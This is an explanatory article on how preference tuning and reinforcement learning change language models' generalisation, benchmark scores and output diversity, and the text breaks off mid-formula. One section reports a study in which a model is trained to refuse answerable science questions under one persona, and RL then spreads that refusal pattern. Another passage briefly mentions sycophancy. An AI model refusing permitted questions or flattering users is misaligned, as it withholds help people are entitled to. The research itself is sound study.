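# Effects of preference tuning and benchmark optimisation on the generalisation of language models

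## How language models are trained, tuned and tested

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that developers build in two broad phases. In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, until it predicts that text well. In post-training, the developer adjusts the network to answer questions and follow instructions, training it partly to give answers that people prefer and partly to give answers that a program can confirm as correct. Developers and outside researchers then run the finished model on sets of test questions and publish the scores.

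Any model built this way raises the questions of what tuning changed, particularly on inputs unlike the tuning data, and what test scores show about the model's abilities. These questions are hard to separate because most evidence about the effects of tuning comes from test scores.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Pretraining adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of that probability, summed over the training texts (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*). To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt can yield different answers.

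This phase produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since a list of questions is a plausible document, whereas a tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, because a model learns the statistics of text in pretraining, while a user wants it to perform a task. They also explain that developers cannot train directly on the user's goal for many tasks, such as giving a funny reply, because nobody can write that goal down as a formula.

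Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model to imitate example answers. People write prompts together with the answers the model should give, and the developer continues training on those pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described what became the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and tuned the base model GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The training rule is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt. They also place special markers around each turn of a conversation to show consistently where a question ends and the model's answer begins.

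Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is limited because it trains the model to imitate a single target answer for each prompt. Its theoretical optimum assigns all probability to that answer. A good answer in different words gets no more credit than a bad one, except for any tokens it shares with the target.

### From comparisons to a reward

Preference tuning supplies the missing information about which answers are better. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so the developer samples several answers to one prompt from the SFT model and asks labellers which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The data are noisy, as the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about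 73% of the time. The data also reflect the preferences of a particular group. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to human values in general.

The developer next trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, links that number to the labellers' choices:

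P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a probability of about 73%, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

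The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. The formula also gives each answer a single strength and treats disagreement between labellers as noise around it. It therefore cannot represent a group of labellers who mostly prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, or two groups who want opposite things. An answer's truth affects its reward only so far as labellers notice and prefer it.

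### Optimising the reward without drifting too far

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Early recipes usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this adjustment. This stage needs prompts (Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000) but no new human labels.

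Left alone, the process would chase whatever the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that this stage started from, normally the SFT model. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the starting model, x for a prompt and y for an answer. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one samples answers from the model in training, takes the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) for each, and averages the results. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty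 the language model can collapse to a single high-reward answer.

The weight β sets the strength of the restraint, and a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. Notation varies, which causes real confusion. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the penalty weight as 1/β, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty. With β as the penalty weight, the objective has an exact solution:

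π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then divides each result by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities again sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer a starts at 90% with a reward of 0, and answer b starts at 10% with a reward of 1.

| Penalty weight β | Multiplier on b, exp(1/β) | Probability of b at the optimum |
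|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.96% |

The Bradley-Terry formula assigns a reward gap of 1 when 73% of judgements favour b. When β is small, tuning therefore turns a fairly mild majority among labellers into near certainty in the model, as Dierking and colleagues also point out. This amplification is one way tuning reduces output diversity, the variety among a model's answers.

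The solution also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, and a very improbable one needs a very large reward to become likely. The optimum therefore only reweights answers the starting model could already produce. Actual training, however, stops after a finite number of steps, and each adjustment to the network for one prompt also shifts its behaviour on others, including prompts that never appeared in training. The formula does not cover those prompts, so researchers have to test how a tuned model behaves on them.

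### DPO and RLVR

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the language model: r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Z(x) is impractical to compute because it is a total over every possible answer. However, it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between their rewards. The developer can then train the language model directly on the loss −log sigmoid(β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β log[π(b)/π₀(b)]), where a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one. Each training step raises the probability of a relative to b, and the step is larger where the model's implied ranking of the pair is more wrong. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed collection of pairs, so the developer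 need not generate fresh answers during training, as RLHF requires, which takes considerable computing.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, introduced the name. The program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or runs a suite of tests on the answer to a coding problem. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective in the same form as for RLHF, with the KL penalty weighted by β. Lambert reports that many developers of later reasoning models dropped the penalty because their training runs had grown longer and a checker is harder to over-exploit than a learned reward. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers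 to each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the all-wrong case as an exploration problem. Developers often keep only problems that the starting model solves some of the time, for instance in 20% to 80% of attempts.

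Developers now combine these methods. The Tülu 3 developers used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. By 2026 some developers were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into a single model. The makers of the leading commercial systems do not publish their full procedures. Outsiders can therefore seldom trace a released assistant's habits to one stage of training. Evidence about what a particular kind of tuning does comes mainly from experiments in which researchers train the models themselves and change one thing at a time.

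### Benchmarks, gaps and repeated attempts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually an average over the tasks, such as the percentage the model gets right. A typical example is HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). It has 164 short programming problems, each describing what a Python function should do, with an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem to check the function's output. An answer counts as correct only if it passes the tests, so each problem is worth about 0.6 of a percentage point. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on public code repositories, which already contained solutions to many existing problems. Test material in the training data is called contamination.

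For tasks with no correct answer to check against, a common score is the win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The judge is often another language model, in which case the score measures human preference only indirectly.

A benchmark's inputs are in-distribution if they are of the kind used in training, and out-of-distribution if they are not. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) tuned models to summarise posts from the forum site Reddit, then tested them on other Reddit posts (in-distribution) and on news articles (out-of-distribution). The generalisation gap is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score, so a model that scores 70% on posts and 60% on articles has a gap of 10 points. The gap should be read alongside both scores,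 because a small gap doesn't by itself show good performance. A model that scores 30% on both tests has no gap at all. "Out of distribution" is also relative to a stage of training. News articles were new to the models' tuning in that experiment, but the web text used to train a base model almost certainly includes many of them.

Because generation is random, a score depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

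pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 5%, the chance of at least one success is about 40% in ten attempts and over 99% in a hundred. The benchmark's score is the average of this chance over its problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different scores at ten attempts. If one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and another solves every problem on half its attempts, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At ten attempts, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%.

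In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a result that is too low on average, because the formula is concave in p. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k samples chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one, and it is an unbiased estimate of pass@k. They also note that pass@k assumes an oracle that picks out the right answer, which a programmer without unit tests does not have. *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (2024) observes that researchers have moved toward reporting only pass@1 as models have improved, though larger values of k remain informative on hard problems.

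### What a model can do and what it does by default

Pass@1 and pass@k differ because a model may be able to do something it seldom does. The base model that responds to a question about France with another about Germany would score badly on a geography quiz, and a little SFT could raise its score sharply without teaching it any geography. Rafailov and colleagues similarly describe the purpose of preference tuning as selecting the wanted behaviour from a model's much wider knowledge and abilities.

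Dierking and colleagues separate two things that tuning can change: a model's default behaviour, which is what it produces on a neutral prompt, and its steerability, which is how faithfully it adopts another perspective when explicitly asked to. They also divide steering failures into "can't", where the model is unable to identify the answer that fits the request, and "won't", where it identifies that answer but still gives its usual one. An ordinary benchmark run records the same wrong answer in both cases.

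Researchers disagree about how far tuning goes beyond selection. Lambert has long described post-training as elicitation, and compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, around which a good team can make large improvements over a season. He rejects the stronger claim that tuning teaches little more than style and format, and he now thinks the elicitation view fits light tuning better than the heavy reinforcement learning used for frontier models. The dispute is hard to settle by testing. Reliable success under some prompt shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails under every prompt a researcher has tried may still succeed with another.

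## How preference-tuned models perform on unfamiliar inputs

Developers tune a model on a limited set of prompts, but users then send it almost anything. Kirk and colleagues ran an early controlled study of how models tuned in different ways perform on prompts outside the tuning set, and later work has mostly extended or questioned its results.

### Reddit posts, news articles and multi-step requests

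Kirk and colleagues compared three methods on LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They trained one copy with SFT only and another with SFT followed by RLHF, using PPO and a KL penalty weight of 0.05. The third method, best-of-16 sampling, draws 16 answers to each prompt from the unchanged SFT model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Comparing this method with RLHF helps separate the benefit of having a reward model from the effect of training against one. Best-of-16 sampling takes a lot of compute to use, because the model writes 16 answers for each one the user sees.

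The summarisation models were trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 chose between each model's summary and a human-written one. On both posts and articles, it chose best-of-16 summaries most often, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. RLHF therefore performed better than SFT on unfamiliar inputs, but its generalisation gap was not smaller.

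The reward model picked the summary that people preferred in 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. Human annotators also agree with each other less often about news summaries (about 66% of the time, against 70% for Reddit), which makes the news preferences harder for any model to predict. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model may be no worse at judging news summaries than Reddit ones. The gap between Reddit and news performance was the same for SFT and best-of-16, which supports this. If the reward model had also deteriorated on news, best-of-16 would have had a larger gap, because it would have chosen less well among summaries that were already worse.

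The instruction-following experiments used models released by AlpacaFarm, an earlier project on learning from preferences. The in-distribution test contained new instructions generated in the same way as the training set. AlpacaEval drew its instructions from several open datasets, and Sequential Instructions contained requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. RLHF scored highest on all three tests. Its generalisation gap matched the others' on AlpacaEval but was much smaller on Sequential Instructions. In direct comparisons, RLHF's win rate against SFT was slightly higher on AlpacaEval than on the in-distribution test, by about 3.5 points.

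Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow as inputs move further from the training data. This is plausible, but only one test strongly supports it. They also note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which may suit multi-step requests or simply appeal to the judge.

The use of GPT-4 as the judge is a more serious concern for the news results. GPT-4 agreed with existing human preference labels about as often as people agree with each other. But when people rated summaries of 25 news articles, they preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 30% of the time, and the SFT model's equally often. On the same material, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. A percentage based on 25 articles has a standard error of about 9 points, so this check neither confirms nor rules out a real advantage for RLHF.

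Kirk and colleagues also trained OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, instead of LLaMA, and scored the results with a separate reward model instead of GPT-4. They split the Reddit data by length, sentiment or forum and trained on only part of it. At the largest model size, best-of-16 again scored highest and SFT lowest on all three splits. This supports the ranking, although a reward model trained on similar human preferences may give higher scores to methods that optimise for those preferences.

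### What the generalisation gap includes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer base models and five preference-tuning methods. These included KTO, which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad, and ORPO, which combines imitation and preference learning in one stage. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the summaries against human-written references. The table shows some win rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

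| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT, then ORPO, on Reddit only | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| SFT, then KTO, on Reddit only | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 |
| The same SFT, then KTO on Reddit preferences | 60.9% | 55.4% | 5.5 |
| The same SFT, then GRPO on Reddit preferences | 67.9% | 60.7% | 7.2 |

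The base model had a gap of 29 points before any tuning, so that gap must come from the difficulty of the two tasks, the quality of their reference summaries and what the model learned in pretraining. Training on Reddit with KTO more than tripled the win rate on news but left the gap almost unchanged, so the gap alone does not show this improvement.

In the lower rows, including news articles in SFT brought the news win rate to 57.3% without any preference tuning. Further tuning on Reddit preferences lowered that rate slightly with KTO and raised it by about 3 points with GRPO. For this model, including some news articles in SFT mattered more than the choice between KTO and GRPO.

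Karouzos and colleagues obtained still higher scores by having a larger model write summaries of news articles to serve as the preferred answers. SFT on these summaries gave Llama a win rate of 83.4% on news. However, this training meant that news articles were no longer unfamiliar to the tuned models, and it made their answers much more alike. The judge may also favour some features of the larger model's writing. They checked the judge against human ratings on question answering, where it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they didn't establish how reliable it is on summaries.

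### The loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues also measured output diversity in the summarisation models. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how many different word sequences the summaries contained, how similar their meanings were according to a model that represents sentences as vectors, and how often their sentences implied or contradicted each other. The RLHF model's summaries of a single post were much less varied than the SFT model's on the first two measures, but the third showed no meaningful difference.

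RLHF also reduced variety across posts, though by less, so its summaries of unrelated posts were more alike than those from SFT. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but showed no such loss on the measures of wording and meaning. This suggests that the training itself contributes to the loss, since choosing answers with a reward model can't fully explain it. Kirk and colleagues found no clear diversity differences in the instruction-following models, but their measures suit short texts better than the longer answers those models write.

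In tests with KL penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, larger weights generally gave less varied summaries for each post, even though they should hold the model closer to the more varied SFT model. The summaries were also generally worse, as one would expect. One would not predict the drop in variety from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, and the paper offers no explanation for it.

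### Changing the rules of a task

Experiments with checkable answers need no judge, and they show a sharper contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to write an equation that combined four card values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and "east", then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time.

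The model first received some supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing for each. These are the results under the changed rules, measured by success rate for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation.

| Task | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
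| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) improved performance under rules not used in training, while further supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced it. The same happened when the inputs looked different from the training data. For models trained on routes in New York, navigation success in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

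The title overstates these results. On the card game, RL's gains were only a few points and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. RL raised performance on the text version by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one. SFT's collapse in navigation is a real failure, but it doesn't prove that the model lost its spatial ability. A model trained to answer "north" would score close to zero if it kept doing so when only "left" and "right" were accepted, even if it could still work out the route.

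Whether RL worked also depended on the SFT that came before it. Every RL run on the text card game failed when it started directly from the base model, because the checker could not score the model's rambling answers. RL also could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. Chu and colleagues conclude that RL works poorly when the starting model is either badly undertrained or heavily overfitted.

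A 2026 study of models that handle images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attributes the gap in generalisation largely to data and tries to close it by filtering the SFT examples. If better examples can close the gap, Chu and colleagues' comparison partly reflects the examples their SFT model was trained on.

### Training on the model's own answers

RLHF and RLVR are forms of on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Such training adjusts the probability of answers the model already produces with some frequency, whereas SFT can make any answer more likely, however unlikely it was at the start.

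Suppose a model gives one correct answer, a, with probability 40%, another correct answer, b, with probability 10%, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The closest model that is always right keeps the same ratio between a and b, giving them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Its KL divergence from the starting model, in the direction used for the RLHF penalty, is log 2, or about 0.69. If the demonstrations all use b, SFT pushes the model toward giving b every time. A model that did so would also always be right, but its divergence from the starting model would be log 10, or about 2.3.

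In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this distance explains how much a model forgets. They trained a small tuned model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO reward depended only on whether the answer succeeded, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. Across dozens of training settings, RL improved performance on the new task with little loss elsewhere, while SFT reached similar scores only by losing older abilities.

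To look for the cause, they used a small image network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to report whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one, so many different patterns of answers were equally correct. The further a network had moved from its starting point on the digit task, the more it had forgotten about clothing, whichever training method they had used. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

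The most informative test used SFT with specially chosen labels. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which fully correct set of answers was closest to what the network already did. SFT on those answers caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from which answers the model learns, because RL finds ones close to the model's existing behaviour.

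Lambert explains the same contrast through the direction of the KL divergence. SFT averages over the demonstrator's answers, so it heavily penalises the model for giving any of them a low probability. RL averages over the model's own answers, so the model can concentrate on a good subset of the answers it already gives. An alternative explanation is that RL also uses wrong answers, by lowering their probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that do and don't use wrong answers, and found that training on the model's own answers mattered more.

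These experiments measure whether a model keeps its old skills, not whether it can apply a new skill to unfamiliar inputs. Staying close to the base model should help when the base model already handles the unfamiliar input well, but has no obvious benefit when the input requires the newly trained behaviour in a new setting, as in Chu and colleagues' card game. Kirk and colleagues mention, but did not test, another possible explanation, which Yoav Goldberg proposed in 2023. Demonstrations can train a model to state things that its own knowledge doesn't support, while RLHF starts from answers the model would already give.

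### When reinforcement learning fails to transfer

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) uses a constructed counterexample to show that training on a model's own answers doesn't guarantee good generalisation. The researchers put a label, either A or B, in front of each of a set of multiple-choice science questions. They then used SFT to teach a small model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, to mix two patterns of behaviour. Answers beginning "I am Alice" were correct for questions labelled A and refusals for those labelled B, while answers beginning "I am Bob" did the reverse. After this training, the model used each name about half the time.

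They next applied RL only to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the name. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were identical. RL had made the Alice pattern, which includes refusing B questions, almost universal. The model could answer both sets, and training changed which pattern it expressed.

The result can be derived for a model that is a weighted mixture of fixed patterns. Training raises the weight of whichever pattern earns the most reward on the training prompts, regardless of how that pattern behaves on other prompts. If two patterns earn the same reward, training widens the gap in favour of the one that started with more weight. RL of this kind therefore does not necessarily keep the ratio between equally good answers, whereas the closest solution in the earlier example does.

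Barzdukas and colleagues found the same result with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, and with two different question sets in place of the artificial labels. They still had to plant the harmful pattern through SFT, and they say their examples probably don't resemble natural failures closely. The experiment shows that RL can improve training performance while destroying performance elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary tuning.

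### DPO's implicit reward under distribution shift

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but the tuned model's probabilities still imply a reward for each answer. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tests how well this implicit reward identifies the answer people prefer, compared with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs of answers.

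One study compared explicit and implicit reward models using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, training on one of three preference datasets and testing on that dataset and five others. The two methods performed about equally on familiar data, where the explicit reward model was ahead in 52% of experiments, but it was ahead in more than 90% on unfamiliar data. Across five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. It also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news, or when only the source of the answers changed.

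A small loss of accuracy can matter when a developer uses the reward to label new training data. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to choose between the model's new answers. Adjusted for answer length, its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

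This is probably because DPO trains one network both to write good answers and to rank them, and ranking may be the easier task to learn separately. However, these results measure only how well the implicit reward ranks answers, so they do not show that a DPO model's own answers must be worse on unfamiliar prompts. The study also did not include models larger than 7 billion parameters.

### A theoretical bound for RLHF

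Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that a policy (the model's rule for choosing answers) will come close to the best possible one if it is trained on enough prompts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the policy's shortfall in the RLHF objective shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts halve the bound.

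The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of fixed, bounded features of the prompt and answer.
- The training process has access to that true reward, so there is no learned reward model to make mistakes.
- The policy has the exact mathematical form of the RLHF optimum, using the same features.
- The training prompts nearly cover the features of every possible prompt and answer, and whatever remains uncovered shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

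"Generalisation" in this theorem means performance on new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, so the theorem doesn't cover a move from Reddit to news. The coverage assumption also requires the training data to contain nearly all the relevant features already, which removes much of what makes an unfamiliar input difficult.

The bound is weaker still for practical training, in which the algorithm updates the model on one randomly chosen prompt at a time. It then contains an extra term that shrinks as the inverse eighth root of the number of steps, so matching the 1/√n rate takes about n⁴ steps, or 10¹⁶ for 10,000 prompts. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real training may do far better for reasons the bound does not capture.

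Li and colleagues confirmed the predicted rates in small simulations rather than on language models. They warn that human preferences may not fit a linear reward, and that relying on the bound in safety-critical uses could lead people to underestimate errors. The theorem is best read as describing when RLHF would generalise under favourable conditions.

### Does tuning only teach style?

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. Their evidence was a 65-billion-parameter model that gave good answers to a wide range of requests after SFT on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

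Gudibande and colleagues reached a related conclusion the same year in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, after training weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. The results impressed human raters, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without much of its factual ability. Imitation did help on a particular task when the data concentrated on it.

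Some later evidence fits the hypothesis. Chu and colleagues say that SFT helped by stabilising the format of the model's answers, so that they could be scored and RL could work. In Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment, RL brought accuracy on the trained label to 63%, close to the 65% the model had scored before they altered it. In both cases, training seems to have brought out an existing ability more than it added a new one.

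Other results are hard to describe as a change of style. Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT models lost performance on unrelated benchmarks. Chu and colleagues found that RL made their model more accurate at recognising playing cards, while further SFT made it less accurate. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* also cites evidence that, for relatively small models, SFT on a stronger model's answers can outperform RL on reasoning. This limits how far Gudibande and colleagues' finding extends, because imitation can improve actual ability as well as the appearance of it when the examples suit the task.

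The hypothesis therefore seems reasonable for a small amount of SFT on general requests, but too strong as a claim about all tuning. Even in the exceptions, it is unclear whether tuning created an ability or made an existing one more reliable, and the same question arises with RLVR.

### The alignment tax

Tuning can also make a model worse at things it used to do well. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF reduced GPT-3's performance on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and called this an alignment tax. They recovered much of the loss by mixing updates from the pretraining task, text prediction, into RLHF.

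Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that the size of this tax depends heavily on how far tuning moves the model. A developer can measure that distance on the new task without testing every older skill. But they rewarded correct answers to checkable tasks, and a reward model trained on human preferences may move a model in quite different directions. Their finding that RL causes little forgetting therefore doesn't show that RLHF avoids the tax, and Ouyang and colleagues measured a loss even with a KL penalty.

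## How preference tuning narrows what a model says

A tuned model can keep its old skills but use them in fewer ways. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the model gives almost the same answer every time to a prompt that has many good answers. (The mode of a distribution is its most probable value.) Kirk and colleagues found a milder loss of variety in summaries of Reddit posts. Later work traces this loss to the training objective, the tastes of the people who rate answers, and the example answers used in SFT.

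### How a slight majority becomes near certainty

Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer a and 45% prefer answer b. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap that reproduces this split is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies the starting odds of a against b by exp(0.20/β). If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the optimum is:

| Penalty weight β | Odds of a against b | Probability of a |
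|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

With β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split exactly. With β = 0.05, the weight Kirk and colleagues used for their RLHF models, the answer that 45% of raters preferred almost disappears. A model that gave answer *a* only 10% of the time before tuning would give it 86% of the time afterwards.

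The reward model is accurate in this example. Always giving *a* would earn the highest average reward, and the language model still gives *b* only because of the KL penalty.

These figures describe the theoretical optimum, which a finite training run may not reach. Dierking and colleagues tested something close to the 55/45 case by using RLHF to train Llama-3.1 toward one side of a set of value questions, varying the share of preference labels that supported that side. With their weakest penalty (β = 0.001 in the notation used here), the model favoured the trained side on 92% of held-out questions when all the labels supported it, 93% when three-quarters did, and 70% when 55% did.

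The 55/45 reward models learned a typical gap of 0.01 or less, far below the theoretical 0.20. This may be partly because Dierking and colleagues simulated disagreement by reversing the label on 45% of the questions, which gave the reward models one verdict per question instead of a split among raters on each. The resulting models scored the majority's side higher on only about two-thirds of held-out questions, which probably explains most of the 70%.

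Real training can depart from the formula in other ways too, as it did when larger penalties gave Kirk and colleagues less varied summaries.

### A narrow target by design

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even a perfect training algorithm would produce mode collapse. They show that each update under the KL-penalised objective moves the model toward the objective's exact solution, which they call the target distribution. The rewards, the starting model, and the type and weight of the penalty determine the target's shape. When the weight is as low as 0.001, small differences in reward concentrate the target on effectively one answer, so a model that optimises the objective correctly collapses onto that answer.

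RLVR has a different problem. Correct answers typically earn equal rewards, so they keep their starting ratio in the target. If one correct solution starts out 99 times as likely as another, it stays 99 times as likely however small β is. Weakening the penalty helps remove wrong answers but doesn't increase the share of unusual answers among the correct ones. Barzdukas and colleagues found that actual training can even widen the gap between equally rewarded patterns of behaviour.

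GX-Chen and colleagues found that one proposed fix, replacing the usual penalty with the forward KL divergence, doesn't reliably preserve variety in reinforcement learning. The forward KL divergence averages over the starting model's answers instead of those of the model in training. People often expect it to preserve variety because, like SFT, it penalises a model for dropping answers. But changing the penalty also changes the target, and the new target can be just as narrow.

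*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument with a different emphasis. It attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as an opposing force that developers must tune carefully. The 55/45 example fits both descriptions. A larger β preserves more of the minority answer but also limits every other improvement the reward was meant to bring.

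### Raters who prefer familiar text

Both arguments take the rewards as given. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that preference data already favour common answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues use the term "typicality bias" for the resulting preference for conventional text. It is separate from sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear.

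They represent the bias by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y|x)

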